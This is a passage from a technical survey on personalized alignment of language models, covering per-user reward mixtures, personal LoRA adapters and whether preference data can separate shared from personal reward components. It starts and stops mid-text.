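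Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, give each user their own mixing weights instead. One version of PAL turns answers into points in a space that all users share, where similar answers lie close together. Users also share $K$ prototypes, which are typical ideal points, and each user's own ideal is a weighted average of them:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\Big\|\,f(x,y) - f\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k\Big)\Big\|^2$$

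Here $p_k$ is a prototype, $f$ is the shared map into the space, and user $u$'s weights $w_{u,k}$ are nonnegative and add up to one. Answers closer to the user's ideal point get higher rewards.

If the space measured only length, with one prototype at 1 paragraph and the other at 5, a user who mixes them with weights 0.75 and 0.25 would have an ideal of 2 paragraphs. Users don't have to belong to either group, whereas in MiCRo each choice comes from exactly one group. But the mixture can't represent a user who wants 7 paragraphs, because no weighted average of 1 and 5 reaches 7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a deployed system should keep learning new prototypes.

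A second version of PAL has prototypes that change with the prompt, and its reward is a weighted sum of $K$ shared scores, so it closely resembles LoRe. When the gate in a mixture of experts takes the person as an input, the mixture differs from a weighted sum of basis rewards mostly in terminology.

PAL works well when the data contains clear groups. In one test, Chen and colleagues used comparisons of summaries in which a majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes and 10 comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices. A personalised form of DPO predicted about 55%, although it nearly matched PAL on users it had trained on. In a test with images, half the simulated users liked red tints and half liked blue. PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single reward.

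The researchers built those groups into the data themselves. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's real choices between generated images, PAL beat the best earlier model with only one prototype, so it did not need to divide the population. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way people collect such data, because raters who follow a strict rubric apply its criteria instead of reporting their own preferences.

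PAL's theory explains why sharing prototypes reduces the data needed from each person. With enough users, the number of comparisons each person must supply grows with the number of prototypes rather than the length of the embedding. The guarantee requires a number of users on the order of the embedding's length squared, which is about 17 million for an embedding of 4,096 numbers, ignoring constant factors. PAL's experiments did well with far fewer users, so the theorem is a better guide to the general tendency than to the number of users needed in practice.

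The gate can also depend on facts about the person's background, a middle option between the prompt and the individual. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) uses such a gate to model judgments about who should get humanitarian aid first. Its eight experts give different weights to the same seven ethical criteria. In a test on an artificial population with hidden groups, it recovered the groups fairly well, scoring 0.67 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It has not yet been trained on real data. Even if it works on real people, two people with the same recorded background will get the same weights.

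Every method in this family also assumes that there are groups to find. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that group-based rewards rely on stable, coherent groups, and that real users' preferences may be too fluid to form them. PAL's mixing weights relax the assumption by letting users sit anywhere between the prototypes, but each user still has one fixed position, which can't represent someone who wants brevity at work and long explanations at home.

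### Where the agreement goes

MiCRo has $K$ rewards and no shared term. If every group prefers correct arithmetic, the model has to represent that preference in the $K$ rewards, but its training data provides little signal for learning it.

Shen and colleagues remove every training pair in which one answer wins on all attributes, so that the remaining preferences are diverse. In HelpSteer2 this removes only 131 pairs, too few to matter much. The choice of dataset matters more. For every preference in RPR, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate a criterion that reverses it, so no answer wins on every criterion.

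Wang, Dong and colleagues wanted clean labels for HelpSteer2, so they collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed best. They also excluded raters who often disagreed with others, and they dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. The final dataset leaves out about half of all annotations. This filtering removed most of the disagreement between people before MiCRo trained on the data. MiCRo's experts therefore learn to separate disagreement between attributes, for example when the more correct answer is also the less detailed one, so "subpopulations" is a loose term for them.

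The agreement could come from the backbone, the frozen model underneath the experts. MiCRo's backbone is a reward model trained with a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). It was trained to tell good answers from bad ones before the experts were added, and every expert takes its output as input. This probably explains why MiCRo keeps its general ability to judge answers. On RewardBench it scored 88.7% after training on HelpSteer2 and a safety dataset, while a single reward on the same backbone scored 87.4%. But the backbone supplies only the numbers that describe an answer. Each expert has its own weights for those numbers, and the weights can be negative.

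Agreement could also appear as overlap between the experts. The experts overlap a good deal in HelpSteer2, where each of the five predicted all five attributes better than chance. They overlap much less in RPR. One expert got 100% of the clarity comparisons right, 96% of those on factual accuracy and 28% of those on linguistic creativity, while another got 28%, 31% and 95%. The second expert preferred the less accurate answer in most of the factual accuracy comparisons, so these experts do not agree on factual accuracy.

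A developer could try to find a consensus by counting a preference as shared only when every expert has it. This is stricter than averaging the experts, but it is meaningful only to the extent that the experts match actual groups of people.

Some of what people agree on may also be missing from every expert. MiCRo's loss does not require an expert to keep what the others have in common. Shen and colleagues warn that an expert may learn harmful preferences, and they recommend testing each one on safety data and switching off any that favours the rejected answers. This test would be much less necessary if all experts had to build on one shared judgment.

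### Sparse experts that people can describe

If experts are to serve as separate parts of a model, people should be able to tell what each one does. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined this by training several mixtures with the same architecture and the same data but different losses. They found that MiCRo's gate was as good as useless for the purpose. On a scale where 0 means that each prompt goes to one expert and 1 means that all experts get equal weight, it scored 1.000. A plain mixture without MiCRo's penalty scored 0.996. (Shen and colleagues show examples in which the weights do vary with the prompt, on different data.)

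Wang, Mu and colleagues then added three terms to the loss. A sparsity term rewards the gate for sending each prompt to only a few experts. A balance term rewards it for using all experts about equally over a whole batch, which prevents collapse without forcing every prompt to be split evenly. A diversity term penalises correlation between the experts' reward gaps, so that the experts don't duplicate one another.

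The legibility measurements used Reddit questions from four areas (academic, professional, cooking and fiction). The models never saw the area labels. Each expert got the label most common among the 50 validation prompts on which the gate gave it the most weight. "Purity" is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that have the same label as the expert, and "specialisation" is how many percentage points more accurate the expert is in its own area than the average expert.

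The researchers tested whether the experts could be recombined. They trained the mixtures on general preference data, froze the experts, and then adjusted only the gate, using 50 comparisons for a new attribute from RPR.

| Model | Accuracy on Reddit data (%) | Purity (%) | Specialisation (points) | RPR accuracy after adjustment (%) | Gain from adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 70.7 | – | – | – | – |
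| Plain mixture | 72.9 | 60.8 | −0.4 | 53.5 | 9.6 |
| MiCRo | 72.6 | 50.3 | 0.2 | 53.3 | 9.4 |
| Sparse, diverse experts | 70.2 | 84.8 | 5.6 | 72.1 | 25.8 |

MiCRo's purity of 50.3% is less impressive given that academic questions make up 41% of the test set. The sparse experts were clearly easier to interpret, but they were 2 to 3 points less accurate than the other mixtures on Reddit and about 1 point less accurate on the larger general dataset. Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on Reddit mainly to the gate, which often fails to pick the best expert for broad areas such as academic questions.

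The gain from recombining experts also appeared in further tests, though its size varied. With a different backbone, the sparse experts reached 80.2% and the plain mixture 65.9%. After training on comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, the two models had almost equal final accuracies, 79.2% and 78.7%. Another test used five artificial users, each defined by weights on ten existing reward models. Adjustment improved the sparse experts by 2.5 points and made the plain mixture slightly worse. None of these tests tracked a real person's preferences over time.

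The mixture of experts divided the prompts by kind of question. A language model summarised the prompts that each expert received, and its summaries include competitive mathematics problems, requests for code, legal advice and requests for help with illegal activities. A mathematics expert can be very useful, but it doesn't represent a group of people who hold a different view of mathematics.

The list of prompts shows which questions an expert handles, but not which answers it prefers. In a follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the same group instead looks at the pairs of answers on which an expert has the most influence, measured as its gate weight times the gap between its scores for the two answers. On the Reddit data, the expert and the whole model preferred the same answer in 93% of these pairs, compared with 62% for the earlier sparse experts, whose pairs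 were chosen by gate weight alone. The group warns against treating the patterns it finds as "desirable or universally shared human values".

The diversity term makes experts less likely to share a common core of values. If every expert scores wrong arithmetic far below correct arithmetic but separates other answers only slightly, their reward gaps rise and fall together, and the term penalises this as duplication. It reduced the average correlation between experts from 0.59 to 0.01. Experts can still agree to some extent, because correlation doesn't reflect the average margin by which they all favour the better answers. A developer can protect the common core by storing it in a separate component that the diversity term doesn't apply to.

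### Disagreement and plain noise

A mixture can improve predictions without dividing people into groups. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a mixture of experts to robot control, where people compare short recordings of simulated robots. Its four experts share the layers that process the robot's states and actions over time, but combine the two differently. The gate receives the robot's movement as input and no information about the annotator.

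Across six walking and running tasks, robots trained with PrefMoE scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for those trained with a single reward of the same design. The difference was negligible with labels from 10 annotators, but it grew as the researchers spread the same number of comparisons across more annotators, up to 100. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the experts capture different criteria, such as a stable gait and fast forward progress. They report that the gate spreads its weight almost evenly and the mixture has no advantage where annotators seem to apply the same criterion, as in a door-opening task.

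In another experiment, they flipped a random share of the labels, which adds errors but no new point of view. For every additional 10% of flipped labels, the single reward lost about 6.8 points and PrefMoE about 3.4. So a mixture copes better with random mistakes as well as with differences of opinion, and we can't use a performance gain alone to tell the two apart.

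## How is the separation carried into the policy's own weights?

A reward model only scores answers. Even if it separates people perfectly, they all get the same answers unless something about the policy also differs from user to user. A full copy of the policy for each user would do this, but a copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Developers therefore usually keep one large model frozen and add small adapters. In place of shared and personal rewards, there are now shared and personal weights:

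$$W_u = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{shared}} + \Delta W_u$$

$W_0$ is one of the frozen model's weight matrices, $\Delta W_{\text{shared}}$ is an update trained on everyone's data, and $\Delta W_u$ is user $u$'s own update. Some designs leave out one of the updates.

In the reward $s + d_u$, an answer's shared score $s$ is the same whatever its personal score $d_u$ is. The effects of shared and personal weight updates don't add in this way, because each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before it. A personal update in layer 3 changes the input to a shared update in layer 4, so the same shared weights can produce different behaviour for different users.

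### What a LoRA adapter does

The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers, $h$, into another, $Wh$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows:

$$\Delta W = BA = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$$

Each term in the sum is a rank-one direction. The number $a_i^\top h$ measures how strongly the input matches the pattern $a_i$, and the adapter adds $b_i$ multiplied by this number to the output. If $a_i$ matched requests for advice and $b_i$ pushed the output towards brevity, this direction would shorten the model's advice. Real directions don't come with such labels. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter with $r = 8$ has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix.

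The individual directions are not unique. Multiplying $B$ by an invertible matrix and $A$ by its inverse changes every $b_i$ and $a_i$ but does not change the update, so a fair comparison of two users' adapters has to use the product of each user's $B$ and $A$.

### Private, shared and generated adapters

The simplest design gives every user a private adapter. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, OPPU, as its reference point. OPPU starts from a model already adapted to a task with data from many users, freezes it, and fits a separate LoRA adapter to each user's history. In the paper's setup, each adapter has 4.19 million parameters and takes up about 8 megabytes. Each adapter learns from only one person's data, so thousands of adapters may each have to learn the same thing.

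Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, instead give all users the same directions and vary only how much of each direction a user gets. Their method, LatentPersonal, inserts one number per direction between the two LoRA matrices:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\mathrm{diag}(z_u)\,A = \sum_{i=1}^{r} z_{u,i}\, b_i a_i^\top$$

The code $z_u$ has 16 numbers, and every layer uses the same 16. The frozen model processes a few of the user's past exchanges, and a small network called the encoder turns the average of the model's internal representations into the code. During training, the code is inferred from some of a user's exchanges and the loss is measured on others, so memorising the first set does not reduce the loss. After training, $A$, $B$ and the encoder stay fixed for new users.

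A penalty in training pulls the codes towards zero, where the adapter has no effect and only the frozen base model is left. The researchers tested the method on HiCUPID, a collection of conversations with a personal assistant, using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On a scale of 0 to 100, the base model scored 16.1 alone and 37.9 with the average of the training users' codes. So the typical user's code is not zero, and the average of these supposedly personal codes holds some of what users have in common. Reward Basis Decomposition separates the average from individual departures in its weights. LatentPersonal does not do this with its codes, though it could.

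A third option is to train a network that generates the adapter. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, designed one for phones, which can run a small language model but don't have the memory to train it. The generator takes up to eight of the user's past texts and outputs a complete LoRA in a single pass. It summarises the texts using the phone's own frozen model with an extra adapter. Small networks then turn the summary into the LoRA matrices, each roughly a weighted combination of 16 learned matrices. For a model with 1 billion weights, the generator adds 14.1 million shared weights, and the phone stores a personal adapter of 630,272 weights. The phone can delete the generator afterwards.

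The researchers note that the generator works well for people who resemble the training users or fall between them. They expect it to work poorly for "iconoclastic" users, and think only fine-tuning on such a person's own data would help much.

Both papers include a model with one adapter shared by all users, so we can work out how much of the improvement over the frozen base comes from personalization. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores. The LatentPersonal scores use one past exchange per user, and the generator scores use the smallest model and adapter tested.

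| Task | Frozen base | One adapter for everyone | User's own adapter | Another user's adapter | Share of the gain that needs no personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant conversations (LatentPersonal) | 16.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 33.7 | 82% |
| Amazon reviews (generator) | 23.1 | 33.1 | 34.1 | 31.9 | 91% |
| Reddit posts (generator) | 22.9 | 26.7 | 27.7 | – | 79% |
| Titles of scholarly papers (generator) | 5.4 | 41.2 | 41.7 | – | 99% |

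Most of the gain comes from adapting to the task. The personal part still contains some information about the user, because another user's adapter did worse than the common one in both tests that tried it. The size of the personal gain is less certain, because the 95% interval around LatentPersonal's 41.6 is about 4 points either way, nearly as large as its lead over the common adapter. On Amazon reviews, the generated adapters improved ROUGE-1 for 77% of users, but Augenstein and colleagues found that they predicted the user's actual text better than the common adapter for only 40%. A version of the generator trained with a different objective improved that prediction for 98% of users with almost the same ROUGE-1 score, so the 40% result may be due more to the training objective than to the generator's design.

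### A mixture of policies

A developer can also train several policies and mix their outputs, as a mixture of experts does with rewards:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = w_1(x)\,\pi_1(y \mid x) + \dots + w_K(x)\,\pi_K(y \mid x)$$

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) trains such a mixture directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Each training round first computes each expert's responsibility for a recorded choice, which is the expert's weight times the probability it gives the choice, divided by the total of these products for all experts. If two experts have equal weights and give the choice 90% and 30%, their responsibilities are 75% and 25%. Each expert then takes a DPO step scaled by its responsibility. The experts can be separate models or share every layer except the last. In Mix-DPO, the weights $w_k$ are the same for all prompts, and in MoE-DPO a gate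 sets them for each prompt. The gate could also take details about the user as input, but the experiments didn't test this.

The main experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. The comparisons rewarded positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar. Compared with ordinary DPO, three experts with shared layers scored higher on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216) but lower on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). The experts' average responsibilities started at one third each and ended at 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. Bohne and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, and the experts did score differently on the three qualities when used alone. But if each expert had taken over one kind of comparison, its average responsibility for that kind would be far above one third.

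The policy objective helps to explain why they stayed so close. It scores answers with a combined reward, $r = \log \sum_k w_k e^{r_k}$, where $r_k$ is expert $k$'s own reward. The derivation then gives each expert a corrected reward:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k - \log\frac{q_k}{w_k}, \qquad q_k = \frac{w_k e^{r_k}}{\sum_j w_j e^{r_j}}$$

Since $q_k/w_k = e^{r_k - r}$, the corrected reward is $r$ for every expert. When all experts also share a frozen reference policy, as they did here, this objective has the same best policy for each of them. Any specialisation must come from how the responsibilities divide the comparisons.

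In a second experiment, the two "user groups" were film reviews and book reviews. MoE-DPO raised the sentiment score from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. These gains are useful, but the experiment separates subjects rather than users with different preferences, much as prompt-only gates do in reward models.

| Design | Frozen during training | Shared by all users | Stored for each person |
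|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapters (OPPU) | Base model and task adaptation | Base model and task adaptation | 4.19 million numbers |
| LatentPersonal | Base model | Base model, LoRA directions and encoder | 16 numbers |
| Generated adapters | Base model | Base model and generator | 630,272 numbers |
| Mix- and MoE-DPO | Reference policy | All experts and the gate | Nothing, unless the gate reads user details |

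### How much private adapters overlap

Nothing forces private adapters to have anything in common beyond the model they start from, so any further overlap might be a shared component that nobody designed. Sui and colleagues looked for such a component in October 2026, using OPPU adapters for Llama-2-7B on four tasks: tagging films, sorting news articles, writing titles for scholarly papers and paraphrasing tweets. Each task had between 49 and 101 users, and each adapter changed 64 weight matrices.

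For each matrix, they set some users aside and used the updates $D_u$ of the other $n$ users to compute

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} \frac{D_u D_u^\top}{\|D_u\|^2}$$

Dividing by the squared size of the update gives every user the same influence. The leading eigenvectors of $C$ are the output directions that these users' updates use most. Sui and colleagues put the top 32 into a matrix $Q$ and calculated how much of a set-aside user's update lies in those directions:

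$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\|Q^\top D_u\|^2}{\|D_u\|^2}$$

The directions learned from other users covered 54% to 68%, whereas 32 random directions out of 4,096 would cover 0.8%. Every user's adapter builds on the same task adaptation, but removing that adaptation's output directions lowered coverage by less than one percentage point, so the coverage does not appear to be left over from it.

Another control tested whether it matters that each adapter is trained on one real person's examples. The researchers pooled all users' training examples, randomly assigned them to invented users with as many examples as the real ones, and trained an adapter for each invented user. They measured how much of the real users' updates the resulting directions covered.

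| Task | Directions from real users (%) | Directions from invented users (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films | 54.1 | 37.7 | 16.4 |
| Sorting news | 62.1 | 41.1 | 21.0 |
| Paper titles | 67.9 | 53.6 | 14.3 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | 62.0 | 46.2 | 15.8 |

Sui and colleagues emphasise the difference, which is large and statistically clear. But the invented users' directions reach 66% to 79% of the real users' coverage, so most of the overlap doesn't depend on which person wrote which example.

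The remaining 14 to 21 points of extra coverage from real users probably reflect common ways in which people differ, such as a preference for plain or ornate titles, or simply the subjects that a person writes about, rather than what people share. Shuffling averages away the differences between people, but something that everybody wants would survive it, because every invented user's examples would also show it. Any agreement is therefore in the coverage that survives shuffling, mixed up with the task and the format of the answers.

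Coverage also does not depend on sign, so people who want opposite things can share a direction, just as they can share a scale in a reward model. For example, a direction learned from an update towards formal wording would cover 100% of the exactly opposite update towards casual wording.

A further measurement by Sui and colleagues bears on whether the same common directions help every user. For eight of these directions, they calculated whether strengthening that part of a user's adapter would help or hurt on a given query, and ranked the directions accordingly. In news sorting, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 for two queries from the same user and 0.06 for queries from different users. In film tagging, the figures were 0.15 and 0.01. Each adapter is already tuned to its user, so the effects of further changes may be mostly noise. Still, the results give no sign that the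 same directions help different users.

### Replacing private adapters

The overlap is good evidence that private adapters waste space. Sui and colleagues replaced them with LINEUP, which trains 32 small adapters on all users' pooled data. LINEUP uses a user's history to select candidates from these adapters, then uses the current query to determine how to combine four of them. Each user also has eight fitted numbers that control a shared set of corrections to the model's internal representations.

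LINEUP did better than private adapters on all six tasks tested. In film tagging, LINEUP was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% for private adapters and 47.0% for the model without personalization. For 1,024 users, LINEUP needs about 151 megabytes in total, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters.

Most of the personalization comes from the user's history rather than the eight numbers. In film tagging, removing the numbers and the corrections they control lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, to 63.4%, while replacing the candidates chosen from the user's history with random ones lowered it to 49.7%. The system therefore has to keep the history, or the 32 scores computed from it, in addition to the 16 bytes that the eight numbers take up. A developer who inspects only those numbers would miss most of what differs between users' models.

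### What the theory assumes and proves

The mathematical case for sharing directions comes from reward models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, start every user from an initial reward model and give user $i$ the update $BW_i$, where $B$ is the same for everyone and $W_i$ is personal. Placed side by side, the updates of all $N$ users form one large matrix:

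$$[\Delta\Theta_1, \dots, \Delta\Theta_N] = B\,[W_1, \dots, W_N]$$

$B$ has only $k$ columns, so this matrix has rank at most $k$. The model thus assumes that all users' updates fit, at least approximately, into the same $k$ output directions. The theory also assumes that rewards change smoothly with the weights and that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model or a similar model. It lets the personal update change the representation of the answers, whereas earlier theories required all users to share one representation and differ only in a final linear layer.

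Liu and colleagues prove that sharing $B$ reduces the number of comparisons needed, relative to both full fine-tuning and separate LoRA adapters. The resulting policies are guaranteed to be close to the best possible, apart from a bias that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are. Counting the weights gives a rough idea of where the saving comes from. For 1,000 users, one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $k = 8$, full fine-tuning learns 16.8 billion weights, separate adapters learn 65.5 million, and adapters with a shared $B$ learn 32.8 million. Sharing $B$ only roughly halves the count for separate adapters because every user still has a complete $W_i$. LatentPersonal shares both matrices, which reduces the count much further.

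The practical gains were modest. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method predicted 74.65% of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. The overlap study concerns policies, but it suggests a reason to be cautious about the assumption, since even 32 common directions left out between a third and almost half of a typical user's update.

The proof does not require users to agree on anything. If half of them have the update $BW$ and the other half have $-BW$, the average update is zero, but the combined matrix has the same low rank as if everyone had $BW$. The theorem covers both populations.

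### Shared weights and shared values

Low-rank structure and overlapping adapters both show that a model can reuse weights across people. Concluding that the reused weights hold shared values requires ruling out more ordinary contents, such as answer format. In the HiCUPID tests, the unadapted model took 2.09 seconds to write an answer with one example in its prompt, while LatentPersonal took 0.90. Prompt length explains little of this difference, because eight examples raised the unadapted model's time only to 2.23 seconds. The adapted model probably writes answers less than half as long. If so, a good part of what it reuses across users is the usual length of a reference answer in the dataset.

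Similarly, a common adapter raised the score for paper titles from 5.4 to 41.2. Researchers' shared values probably don't explain such a large jump. More likely, the model learned to write a title and then stop. Length and format can matter to people, but here the dataset fixed both without anyone asking users whether they approved.

The frozen base model is the largest shared part in all the adapter designs, and no user's data can change it. Its developer chose the training data, the raters and the rules. Even if every user disliked the way the model refuses requests, the refusals would still be in the shared part. A task adaptation trained on pooled data does depend on users, but pooling favours average preferences and those of larger groups, as it does in a reward model.

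A personal update can change the model's behaviour even when the base weights are frozen. The model computes with the sum $W_0 + \Delta W_u$, so the update $\Delta W_u$ can cancel part of what the frozen weights $W_0$ do. Personalization can weaken safety training in this way, which is one reason to combine a personal policy with a separate one that keeps the shared safety rules.

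## Can preference data determine which part is shared?

Even unlimited, error-free preference data would not determine which part is shared. A developer who knew every user's reward exactly would know how any two people differ, but would still have to choose where the common part ends and the personal parts begin. In practice, many datasets don't record who made each choice, and without that record the developer often can't recover the individual rewards either.

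### Moving rewards between the parts

Take the split $r_u = s + d_u$ and any function $f(x,y)$ of the prompt and the answer. Then

$$s + d_u = (s + f) + (d_u - f)$$

Every user's total reward and every predicted choice stay the same for any $f$. If $f = -s$, the shared part vanishes and all rewards become personal. If $f = d_v$ for some user $v$, the shared part becomes $v$'s complete reward, and everyone else's personal part becomes the difference between their reward and $v$'s. More comparisons can't distinguish these splits, because all the splits predict the same choices.

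A developer can remove this freedom by defining $s$, for example as the average of everyone's rewards. But some definitions don't work with comparisons, because comparisons also leave a constant undetermined for each user. In the earlier example of three groups, the largest group scored answer A at +3, the other two scored it at −2, and everyone scored B at +0.5, so the worst-off rule selected B. Adding 10 points to both answers for the two smaller groups changes none of their choices, since they still prefer B by 2.5 points. But their scores are now 8 for A and 10.5 for B, which makes the largest group the worst off with either answer, and the rule selects A. The population average favours A by 0.5 both before and after the change.

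*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. Many sets of user rewards fit the same choices, and under mild conditions only a weighted sum of the users' rewards ranks the answers the same way whichever set is used. The worst-off rule therefore needs evidence beyond those choices to put people's rewards on a common scale.

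Even the average depends on a convention, because the Bradley–Terry model treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences. If one person picks answer A 99% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time, the model scores A 4.6 above the alternative for the first person and 1 above it for the second. But the first person may choose more consistently because they read more carefully, not because they care more about the answer.

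### Mixing the basis rewards

Models with basis rewards have a second kind of freedom. If $V$ holds the basis rewards and $w_u$ a user's weights, then for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = V(RR^{-1})w_u = Vw_u$$

Replacing $V$ with $VR$ and every weight vector $w$ with $R^{-1}w$ therefore doesn't change anyone's reward. Eldagla and colleagues point out that it doesn't change the penalties in Reward Basis Decomposition either, because those penalties depend only on $V\bar{w}$ and $V\delta_u$.

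In the earlier example with detail and warmth, the population's weights were (0.8, 0.2) and one user's were (0.3, 0.8). If we replace the first basis reward with the sum of detail and warmth and keep warmth as the second, the same rewards need weights of (0.8, −0.6) for the population and (0.3, 0.5) for the user. The population's weight on warmth is now negative, although nobody's preferences have changed. A single weight or a single column of $V$ therefore has meaning only relative to a particular set of basis rewards. An analyst could choose $R$ to make a column look as similar as they liked to the direction for "honesty".

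The products $V\bar{w}$ and $Vw_u$ don't have this problem, and Eldagla and colleagues report only quantities of this kind. When they need separate axes, they take the main directions in which users' personal rewards vary and apply a standard rotation to make them easier to interpret. However, enough comparisons from a user can determine $Vw_u$, while $V\bar{w}$ also depends on a rule for dividing the total.

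LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which removes much of the freedom to mix basis rewards, but not always all of it. Suppose every user's weights on two basis rewards lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Two new basis rewards, which mix the old ones in proportions of 75 to 25 and 25 to 75, can reproduce every user's reward with weights that range from 0 to 1 and still satisfy the requirement. ArmoRM avoids the problem because its training ratings fix what each scale measures.

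### What the penalties choose

In Reward Basis Decomposition, the penalties supply the rule for dividing the total. Write $g_u = Vw_u$ for user $u$'s complete reward direction, $\bar{g}$ for the average of these directions, and $m = V\bar{w}$ for the shared one. If every $g_u$ stays fixed, the predictions are fixed too, and $m$ affects only the penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\|m\|^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\|g_u - m\|^2$$

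Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,m = \lambda_\delta(\bar{g} - m)$, and therefore

$$m = \frac{\lambda_\delta}{\lambda_{\text{pop}}+\lambda_\delta}\;\bar{g}$$

With the paper's settings the factor is 0.999, so the shared reward is a mean by construction, whether or not the users agree.

Suppose there are two users, with total weights of +1.0 and −0.6, and one basis reward of unit length. The penalties divide these totals as follows, with the paper's settings in the first row.

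| $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ | $\lambda_\delta$ | Shared weight | First user's personal weight | Second user's personal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | +1.00 | −0.60 |

If one answer scores a point higher than another on this basis reward, the first user picks it 73% of the time and the second user 35% of the time, in every row. The first row has a shared preference for that answer, although the second user dislikes it. In a real fit, the penalties also shrink the totals, so changing the penalties would alter the predictions somewhat. But for any given totals, every row fits the choices equally well.

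Squared penalties lead to averages in other fields too. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022), which combines economic and other forecasts, shows that the best common set of weights is the average, and traces such penalties to work by Evgeniou and Pontil in 2004. A different penalty would give a different shared part. For example, penalising the absolute size of each departure instead of its square would make the shared weight a median.

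*Personalized Federated Vector Autoregression with Personalization Diversity* (2026) uses another rule to divide time-series models into shared and personal parts. It assumes that, for any given coefficient, fewer than half of the participants differ from the shared value. The split is then unique, and the shared value is the one most participants have. For three users with weights of +1.0, +1.0 and −0.6, the shared value is 1.0, while the mean is 0.47. Applying this rule to preferences requires most people to have exactly the same weight, which is a strong assumption about tastes. It also requires a fixed set of basis rewards, because mixing them can remove the majority on one of them.

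Removing the penalty on personal terms doesn't make the split depend only on the data either. By the formula, $\lambda_\delta = 0$ should reduce the shared reward to zero, because the personal terms can then represent everything without penalty. But when Eldagla and colleagues tried this setting, the shared direction alone still predicted choices as well as the full model did. This is probably because training stopped before it reached the optimum, which would mean that the training procedure determined the split. Every comparison updates the shared weights, but only a user's own comparisons update their personal weights, so the shared weights learn common patterns first.

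### What anonymous choices leave out

So far the developer has known who made each choice. Without that information, very different populations can produce the same data. Suppose a population has two opposed groups, with 60% of people picking A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% picking it with probability 0.1. A wins $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$ of single comparisons, the same rate as if everyone picked it with probability 0.58.

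A second, independent judgment from each person separates these cases. In the divided population, the chance that a person picks A both times is $0.6 \times 0.9^2 + 0.4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.49$. In the uniform population it is $0.58^2 = 0.34$. With 100 people the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a fairly small experiment could usually detect the difference.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, generalise this example. If $p_u$ is the probability that person $u$ picks A, then

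$$P(\text{A both times}) - P(\text{A})^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p_u)$$

The left side is 0.15 for the divided population and zero for the uniform one. Counting contradictions also shows the difference. In the divided population, two people disagree 49% of the time, but a person contradicts their own earlier choice only 18% of the time. In the uniform population, both figures are 49%.

There is a third possibility. Some people may have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer.

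| Population | A wins a single comparison | The same person picks A twice | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% pick A with probability 0.9, 40% with probability 0.1 | 58% | 49% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.58 | 58% | 34% | 0% |
| 16% always pick A, 84% guess | 58% | 37% | 84% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the first column of figures. Measuring lasting disagreement requires repeated judgments, and measuring indifference requires a "no preference" option. Telling these cases apart matters because the developer should personalize for the divided population, average out the noise in the uniform one, and ask a better question when most people are guessing.

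These results assume that a person's two judgments are independent once their preference is fixed. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, and a random slip would then look like a lasting preference. Shirali and colleagues describe a way to avoid this using two different questions answered by the same person. A model learns how likely any two choices are to come from one person. The developer then gives the model the same pair of answers twice to estimate the variance, so nobody has to repeat a question. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the model generalises between questions.

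### Finding the average takes more than two judgments

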